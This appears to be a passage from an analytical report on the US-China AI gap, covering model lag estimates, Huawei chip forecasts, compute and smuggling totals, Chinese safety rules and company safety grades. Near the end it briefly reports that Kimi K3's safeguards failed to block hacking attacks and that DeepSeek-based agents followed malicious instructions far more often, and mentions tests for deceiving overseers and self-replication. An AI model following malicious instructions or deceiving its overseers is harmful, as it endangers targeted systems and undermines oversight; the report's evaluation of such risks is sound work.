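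The choice of model is a better reason for doubt. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro. K2.6 scored slightly higher than V4 Pro both on Epoch's index, at 151.0, and in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), at 54 to 52. Epoch's index put K2.6 five to six and a half months behind the American frontier. The margins of error overlap, so V4 Pro may have been just as good. But treating CAISI's eight months as the lag of China's best model, rather than of DeepSeek's, probably overstates the American lead by about two months.

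## How accurate have estimates of China's computing power been?

Nobody outside China can count the country's AI chips, whereas anyone can test an open-weight model. Most chipmakers do not disclose exact sales, as Epoch AI notes in the methodology for its own sales figures. Analysts therefore estimate the total from partial evidence, such as factory equipment, customs records and smuggling indictments, and a mistake about one of these can make the whole estimate wrong.

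### How outsiders count chips

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Some dies come out defective, and the yield is the share that work. To make an AI chip, a packaging plant joins one or more working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data quickly. A company that runs short of either part has to stop, so its output is the smaller of two numbers:

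chips its dies allow = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

chips its memory allows = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its strongest AI chip in 2025, needs two dies and about eight HBM stacks. Suppose a factory spends 5,000 wafers a month on it, each wafer holds 80 dies and 30% of them work. In a year, the dies allow

60,000 × 80 × 0.30 ÷ 2 = 720,000 chips

At a yield of 60%, the estimate doubles to 1,440,000 chips. Published yield figures for SMIC, which makes China's most advanced chips, are rough. Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho Securities put the 910C's yield at around 30%, according to TechNode, which covers Chinese technology. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported only that SMIC's yields were below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. An analyst who used 50%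 instead of 30% would estimate 1.2 million chips from the same factory.

Differences in yield may not change the number of finished chips, because memory can be the limit. With 4 million HBM stacks, Huawei could finish only 500,000 chips at any of these yields and would have to store the extra dies. Stockpiles also make it harder to tell when chips were produced, because a die from 2023 can become a finished chip in 2025. To get from Huawei's output to China's total compute, analysts add the chips that foreign firms sold to China legally, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

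### The Mate 60 Pro

The debate was about the quality of China's chips before it was about their quantity. Engineers name each generation of chipmaking after a size in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. American rules from December 2020 were meant to stop the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from making chips at 10 nm or below, and the October 2022 rules were meant to push it back to processes larger than 14 nm. On August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

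The phone caused alarm in Washington, but its chip technology was not new. SMIC had been selling simpler 7 nm chips for mining cryptocurrency since at least July 2022, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. TSMC had also mass-produced 7 nm chips by 2018 without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the Dutch chip-printing equipment that SMIC could not buy. Withholding the machines made 7 nm production slower and costlier but not impossible.

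In *Tech War or Phony War?*, Douglas Fuller (2023), a political economist at Copenhagen Business School, argued that the setbacks to China's advanced chipmaking had been smaller than expected because the US Commerce Department licensed equipment sales with little regard for its own technical standards. SMIC also ordered machines, ostensibly for its older factories, that it could plausibly use only in its advanced Shanghai factory. Outside vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for SMIC. Fuller relied on a single source close to American equipment makers for the claim about approvals.

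Fuller's explanation fits the earlier rules better than those of October 2022. The 2020 policy presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" for 10 nm and below, which describes almost no tools because factories can reuse as much as 90% of their 14 nm equipment at 10 nm. CSIS cited a Reuters count of 188 licenses for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. SMIC had been working on the process behind the phone's chip since early 2020. Fuller himself reports that the major American toolmakers' sales to China fell for nearly three quarters after October 2022 and jumped only in the third quarter of 2023. The phone was already going on sale that quarter, so machines that arrived then cannot have made its processor.

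The people who were surprised seem to have underrated SMIC because they judged it by what the rules were meant to prevent. Fuller also suggested that strict licensing would eventually push SMIC from 7 nm back to 14 nm, while looser licensing would let it keep making 7 nm chips and perhaps expand. SMIC has since moved forward. According to Epoch AI, its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, roughly half the density of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its newest chips.

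### Huawei's output in 2025

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). He warned lawmakers not to take too much comfort from the number, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

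Much higher figures were already public. A week earlier, TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) had cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascends that year. Mizuho's Rakesh forecast 700,000. In September, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) put the total at 805,000. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000, according to *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times.

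In this table, a negative signed error means that the forecaster underrated China.

| Source | Estimate for 2025 | Signed error against IDC's 812,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June | 200,000 or fewer | −1.40 or lower |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | −0.15 |
| Wall Street Journal, by June | over 800,000 | −0.01 or higher |
| SemiAnalysis, September | 805,000 | −0.01 |

SemiAnalysis had an easier task than Kessler because two-thirds of the year was over when it published. Timing does not explain the difference between Kessler and the Wall Street Journal, whose figure came out before he testified. These forecasts all concern one outcome, so they count as a single case of China being underrated, or of one department underrating it.

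Low estimates were also still cited after better ones had been published. In December 2025, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire also credited SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The September SemiAnalysis report gave a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026.

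Early estimates by independent researchers were also low. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, put Huawei's 2024 output at 200,000 chips and its target for 2025 at 400,000. By April 2026 Epoch AI's data showed about 1.25 million Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs since the start of 2024, roughly double the sum of the two earlier figures.

### Was the comparison fair?

Kessler was describing production capacity, while IDC was counting shipments. A company can ship more chips than its factories produce if it has dies in storage, and Huawei had many. Patel and colleagues estimated that it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. A teardown of the 910C, cited by Epoch AI, found TSMC dies and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

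The TSMC stockpile could reconcile the two numbers. The SemiAnalysis total consists of 653,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and about 152,000 other Ascends, presumably mostly 910Bs, which have one. Together they need about 1.46 million dies. If Chinese factories made only enough dies for 200,000 910Cs, or 400,000 dies, the remaining million or so could have come from the stockpile, which was easily large enough even after Huawei's 2024 production. So Kessler may have been right about how much Chinese factories could make, even though his number was only a quarter of what Huawei shipped.

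SemiAnalysis thought he was wrong about the factories as well. It expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though it expected many of them to be left waiting for memory. McGuire, by contrast, raised the possibility that SMIC had made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. IDC's count can't resolve this disagreement because it includes shipped chips regardless of where their dies were made.

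The lawmakers, though, were asking about supply. Kessler told them that most or all of the 200,000 chips would go to companies in China, and Representative Ami Bera called the figure surprisingly small. It was wrong by a factor of four as an estimate of how many Ascend chips Chinese companies would get.

The Commerce Department's estimate was too low even if some of the figures counted dies instead of chips. If officials had meant 200,000 dies, those would make only 100,000 910Cs, doubling the factor by which their estimate was too low. IDC counted accelerator cards, but even if its 812,000 were dies, they would make about 450,000 chips, still more than twice Kessler's figure.

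A week before the hearing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given the same figure of 200,000, apparently for all advanced chips, including those in smartphones. That cannot be right, because Huawei expected to sell around 20 million phones with its 7 nm processor in 2023 alone. Kessler's figure, which covered only Ascend chips, was at least possible.

### When a fourfold error changes little

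Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. To compare them, it converts each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated processing power. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would make a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure reaches 6%.

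If Epoch AI's estimate is off by a factor of four, as Kessler's was, Huawei's real output could be as high as about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of Nvidia's. It could also be as low as about 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the higher figure, Nvidia's output would be more than six times Huawei's.

McGuire made the same kind of check. His main scenario for 2025 had Huawei producing 400,000 chips, half the number IDC later reported. He also ran the figures with 800,000, which he thought was too high, and found that Huawei would still produce only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. His conclusion about the gap therefore held even though his main scenario was too low.

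Other conclusions depend heavily on the count. Companies shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to IDC. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them and Chinese designers 1.65 million, or 41%. Huawei alone shipped 812,000, a fifth of the total. If it had shipped only 200,000, its share would have been about 6%, and a policymaker would reasonably have concluded that Chinese companies had almost no alternative to Nvidia. TrendForce came close in June 2025, when it projected that domestic chipmakers would take about 40% of China's AI server market.

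H100-equivalents are also a crude unit, because they measure only arithmetic, not software or memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for China, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200 but is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, which depends more on moving data. Huawei's chips probably perform worse than their H100-equivalents suggest, since Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

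### Memory and the forecasts for 2026

The 2025 forecasts were mostly about dies, but the argument over 2026 is about memory. Washington announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. They put China's total supply of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and expected it to run out by the end of 2025.

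After that, they reasoned, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. They thought CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make even a million Ascends. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. The estimate breaks down like this:

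| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Leftover foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

SemiAnalysis's forecast for Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's after adjusting for the different chip. Its total looks far too low mainly because Huawei designed a chip that does not need HBM. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. American analysts made a similar mistake in 1964, when they predicted the date of China's first nuclear test based on the only route to a bomb they could see.

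The dismissal was partly fair because the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei intends it for the stage in which a model processes a prompt, which needs less data movement than generating the answer. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is therefore chips with a narrower use. Epoch AI's estimate falls between McGuire's two scenarios for 2026, 1 million and 2 million chips.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, November 25, 2026) reported that no Chinese memory maker was yet producing HBM in volume, but that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. If Chinese production is that small, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM may be too high, unless the unnamed supplier makes up the difference.

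*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei announced at its annual conference in September 2026 that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early. Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. McGuire had relied on Huawei's 2025 roadmap, which put the 960 in the last quarter of 2027, to argue that Huawei would not beat Nvidia's H200 for two years. That forecast may now prove too late, although Huawei could miss the new date, and nobody yet knows how many 960s it can make.

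Epoch AI expects the gap between Huawei and Nvidia to last. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, that figure would rise only to about 11%.

### How much compute China has altogether

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, spring 2026) gives the most detailed public total. It adds up every source he could find, with a 90% range for each.

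| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sales by foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low end of the total is the sum of the four low ends, and the high end is the sum of the four high ends, to within rounding. That makes the range too wide, unless Zakaria's errors are all in the same direction. The table also shows that the largest item is one of the least certain. Zakaria asked the four biggest American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would tell him.

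OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. All of China, including rented machines, had perhaps one and a half to two times that amount.

The next day ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, based on demand. He added up the computing power that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance need, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two men did not share their results beforehand, so the match looks like strong confirmation.

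It is weaker than it looks. Corvino estimated that 237,000 H100-equivalents run around the clock to serve users. Since such chips are busy only about 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 of them, and training takes another 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000. He then divided by 20%, his guess at the share of all China's chips working at any moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, so he appears to have counted idleness twice. Dividing only the chips at work, about 271,000 with training averaged over the year, gives

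271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million

That is half of Zakaria's figure. Corvino warns that his answer depends heavily on the 20%, since 10% would give 5.6 million and 30% would give 1.9 million.

Smuggling estimates have grown as evidence has come out. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Combined with Zakaria's figures for legal imports and Chinese-designed chips, this implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power physically in China.

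Epoch AI started from public allegations of smuggling, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of equipment to a front company. In the other, journalists found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centers. Epoch AI then guessed what share of smuggling is detected. It chose a central estimate of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders, which gave a slightly higher total.

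The estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS and Zakaria used the CNAS figure for 2024. They do not prove that smuggling is large, but customs data also suggest that it is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. When the Supermicro case became public, Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Quartz reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, has maintained that there is no evidence of diversion, while Kessler has told lawmakers that diversion is a fact.

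Nobody has a confirmed count to check these totals against. A commenter on Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the government counts 16-bit operations. Zakaria's total without rented capacity is 1.8 million. The two figures are close, but the speech included no list of chips to check.

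### From chips to models, and back

If China has so much less compute, its models ought to be much weaker. The size of the expected gap can be roughly calculated. The computing power that goes into the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. If capability depended only on that, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would trail by

ln 7 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 1.36 years

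or about 16 months. Most recent estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models are between three and eight months. Compute does seem to matter, but the chip count by itself would have made Chinese models look at least twice as far behind as they are.

One reason is that a training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. The 2,048 H800s used to train DeepSeek's V3 were less than 2% of the roughly 116,000 that Chinese customers bought legally. Distillation and published methods also let developers who are catching up skip some experiments. Scarcity is more visible elsewhere. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek served R1 slowly to save computing power, and that a shortage of it had slowed work on a model that handles images as well as text.

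A strong Chinese model or a phone with a 7 nm chip does not by itself show that export controls have failed, though Chinese state media drew that conclusion after the Mate 60 Pro and many Western commentators did after R1. Most Chinese developers were using chips that the rules allowed or did not yet cover. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware, according to Blablová and Rahman. The H800 stayed legal until October 2023, and Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. A strong model from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how a tighter rule would have worked. CSIS similarly argued that the phone showed the controls were missing some of their aims, but not that they were useless.

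The behavior of Chinese companies and officials is better evidence on the controls. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the limits on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. Huawei designed half of its 2026 output around inferior memory and then admitted that it could not meet demand. This suggests that the limits constrain Chinese companies. The limits also have a drawback for the United States, because they lead Chinese customers to turn to Chinese suppliers. Fuller found that Chinese factories bought 8.5% of their deposition equipment, which lays thin films on wafers, from domestic toolmakers in 2020 and 25% in the first ten months of 2022, mostly for older kinds of chip.

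Supporters of the controls have overstated their effect as well. SemiAnalysis made one of the few explicit estimates of what would have happened without the memory shortage. It calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000, a difference of roughly 17 times. With Epoch AI's later estimate in place of the 300,000, and both figures in H100-equivalents, the difference is

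3.8 million ÷ 0.88 million ≈ 4.4 times

The shortage would still have cut Huawei's potential output by more than three-quarters, though part of that gap would remain even without controls, since CXMT was only beginning to make HBM. The 5 million figure also depends on the assumption that SMIC could produce dies for that many chips at yields nobody outside the company has confirmed.

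## Are Chinese safety commitments and aims read correctly?

Analysts can test a model and roughly count chips, but they have to infer China's aims and attitudes from speeches, regulations and behavior. Western observers of Chinese AI tend toward one of two readings. In the first, China is racing the United States to AGI and talks about safety mainly for show. In the second, China wants AI for its factories, hospitals and government offices, and takes the risks seriously.

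In *Red Lines*, CNAS analyst Remler (2026) comes close to the first reading on safety, writing that China's governance framework "is not about safety in the Western sense" but an instrument of political control. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, clearly advocates the second reading in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Graylin compares the United States to a hunter chasing a stag (superintelligence) while China collects hares (everyday uses), and calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world.

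Each reading combines a claim about aims with a claim about safety, but one can be true without the other. A country can race toward AGI and worry about it, as several American companies say they do, or it can stay out of the race and still neglect the dangers.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

Beijing's main AI program is AI Plus, which the State Council launched in August 2025. Its targets for 2027 and 2030 measure how widely people and companies use AI, not how capable the best model is. In April 2026 congressional testimony, Chan described AI Plus and the 2017 plan as programs for putting AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services.

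Spending fits that description. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the others would have a strong reason to close that gap with public money.

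Beijing has also restricted its own laboratories' access to American chips. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had still sold none there by the spring of 2026. This is evidence against a sprint to AGI, because a government attempting one would want its laboratories to have the chips. Beijing could still be running a longer race, accepting a slower start to become independent of American suppliers.

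The security company Recorded Future reached a different judgment in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), writing that both countries "almost certainly" see maintaining leadership in the race to AGI as critical to national security. In US intelligence usage, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. The phrase "maintaining leadership" fits the United States better than China, which the analysts found clearly ahead in none of the areas they compared. The report also came out three months before AI Plus. A weaker version of the claim is compatible with Chan's, since Chinese leaders may think AGI matters for security without making it the goal of their programs.

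Translation makes the question harder because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, also means general-purpose AI, or systems that can do many tasks without matching people at all of them. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and preventing its risks. English readers will take this as the announcement of a race if the term is translated as "AGI", but as a reaction to ChatGPT, released five months earlier, if it is translated as "general-purpose AI". The sentence alone doesn't show which meaning the Politburo intended.

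Company leaders are more explicit about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's primary goal in February 2025, and that September called it a step toward superintelligence. Chan acknowledged such statements in the same testimony but argued that policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficiency, adoption and robots. So "China is racing to AGI" fairly describes what some Chinese companies want, but it fits poorly with what the state's programs reward.

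Americans would recognize the difference between an advisory body's recommendation and government policy in their own country. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but a Chinese analyst would be wrong to present that as settled U.S. policy.

It is less clear how long the difference in aims will last. Chan attributes China's focus on practical uses partly to policy and partly to its shortage of compute and capital. If policy explains most of it, more chips would change little, but if scarcity does, China might start racing once its chip supply improves. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 support the policy explanation, though they are only one case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing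 to superintelligence", and the "yet" is needed because this could change.

### Which safety rules bind?

China has issued many AI safety documents, which differ in legal force. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the instruments in this table.

| Instrument | Date | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Binding | Registration and a security assessment before public release |
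| Standard GB/T 45654 | April 2025 | Recommended | Test criteria covering 31 risks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, 2025, 2026 | Guidance | Risk categories, including weapons and loss of control |
| Emergency response guidelines | September 2025 | Guidance | Ten types of incident and four levels of severity |
| Industry safety commitments | December 2024, July 2025 | Voluntary | Testing before and after release |
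| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | July 2025 | Voluntary | Danger thresholds for advanced models |
| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Binding | Ethics committees at universities, institutes and companies |
| Rules for companion chatbots | July 2026 | Binding | Security assessment above 100,000 monthly users |

The binding rules mainly cover content, consumers and registration. The Interim Measures require developers of services that can influence public opinion to show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. The 31 risks in the recommended standard fall under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the existing measures mostly address such harms rather than catastrophes. Companies had registered 302 generative AI services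 by January 2025, according to Recorded Future, so the system is working, but registration gives little information about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

These rules do change behavior. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down the feature that let users create companion characters before the chatbot rules took effect on July 15, 2026, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. Recorded Future judged that the rules slow developers with public products but probably do not impede frontier research, since a laboratory can train and use a model internally without registering it.

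Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risks mainly in non-binding documents. TC260, a technical committee that writes many of China's AI standards, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Version 2.0 covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and adds preventing loss of control as a principle. It also sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated version 2.0 as a useful indication of how Chinese policy specialists think and a possible preview of future standards and regulations.

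TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026, after consulting research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance about whether its development could escape human prediction and control. A page later, the framework's principles name promoting innovation as the first priority. Quoting only one of these passages can make China look either alarmed or complacent.

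Guidance can still matter in practice. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when supervising companies. An American company would probably not treat such a government document as optional, and a Chinese company has more reason to comply. But nobody has to publish the results, so outsiders cannot easily check whether companies comply.

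Some analysts have made the opposite error and read a revised law as stricter than it is. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #23* that the revision created no new binding duties for AI developers.

### Promises by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organized by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterward, including by red teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses). An updated version in July 2025 added promises about abuse "in frontier fields" and high-risk scenarios. Five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one, so at least 22 have signed one or the other. The alliance's secretariat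 is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, which said it would follow up with disclosure and testing.

The commitments contain no thresholds. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, tried to supply some in a framework that other developers could adopt. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger protection and more oversight. Its "red lines" mark unacceptable dangers, such as a model that makes it easier to acquire harmful biological agents, and crossing one can lead to limits on further development or release. Western companies call similar documents frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that 12 companies worldwide published or updated one in 2025. None of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai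 had published its own framework by June 2026.

China also has a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) judge that the association brings together leading experts but faces obstacles in turning ambition into influence.

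American law now requires more than Chinese law on catastrophic risk. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make similar frameworks mandatory. Graylin's remark about heavy regulation is therefore right about public chatbots but misleading about the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers.

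### Who publishes tests of dangerous capabilities?

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceive its overseers, or copy itself to other machines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish such tests when they release major models. Chinese developers usually do not. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking without releasing the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also trains its own models, published a risk analysis in July 2025 that covered seven areas and found that no recent model, Chinese or foreign, had crossed a red line.

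Outside testers fill part of the gap. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI monitor that compares models from 15 developers on hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In February 2026 CAICT, a state-backed institute, expanded its own benchmark to include deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that the institute had invited companies to register for testing. CAICT had earlier examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two of them high risk. Its willingness to fault leading national companies suggests that its testing is not just for show.

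Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that runs safety tests without publishing them from one that runs none. Western analysts may therefore underrate Chinese safety work if they treat a lack of published tests as neglect, but they also have no evidence for assuming that good unpublished tests exist.

### Kimi K3's safeguards

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and the American CAISI is direct evidence of the developer's conduct, because the model's safeguards did not block the attacks. The failure matters since the institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

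Moonshot's safeguards were poor by the standard Chinese companies had set a year earlier, when their updated commitments promised to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. The tests did not measure how much worse they were than American safeguards, because the testers had switched the American ones off. Remler cites a more direct comparison, in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models.

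Open weights also limit what safeguards can do. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests, but people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer that plans to release weights can protect the public more reliably by removing a dangerous skill or delaying the release. Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits three months after it released K3. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, and ByteDance set up a safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. These changes in conduct all came within a few months of the K3 assessment.

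The motive for restricting access to Chinese models is uncertain. Officials may introduce tiered rules for open-weight models that are stricter for riskier systems, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference found it unclear whether talk of restricting access reflects concern about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or fear of leaking technology to rivals. Companies may also want to avoid trouble with foreign regulators. Conduct that makes models safer is worth recording as such whatever the motive, but it is weak evidence about attitudes.

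### What a failing grade measures

The best-known comparison of company safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts, including the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D−. DeepSeek received F, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. The index did not cover Moonshot, ByteDance or Tencent.

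On the American four-point scale, the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74 and the five American companies averaged 1.78, though the American scores ranged from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic. The next table converts the letter grades in each of the six areas into points and averages them. The results are rough because the letter grades are rounded from the reviewers' scores.

| Area | Five US companies | Three Chinese companies |
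|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Chinese and US companies score nearly the same on current harms, where reviewers consider benchmark results, privacy, watermarks, incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba each received C− in this area, ahead of Meta at D− and xAI at F. Grades in the other areas depend heavily on what companies disclose about testing, governance and plans, so a large part of the gap between the countries comes from differences in what their companies publish.

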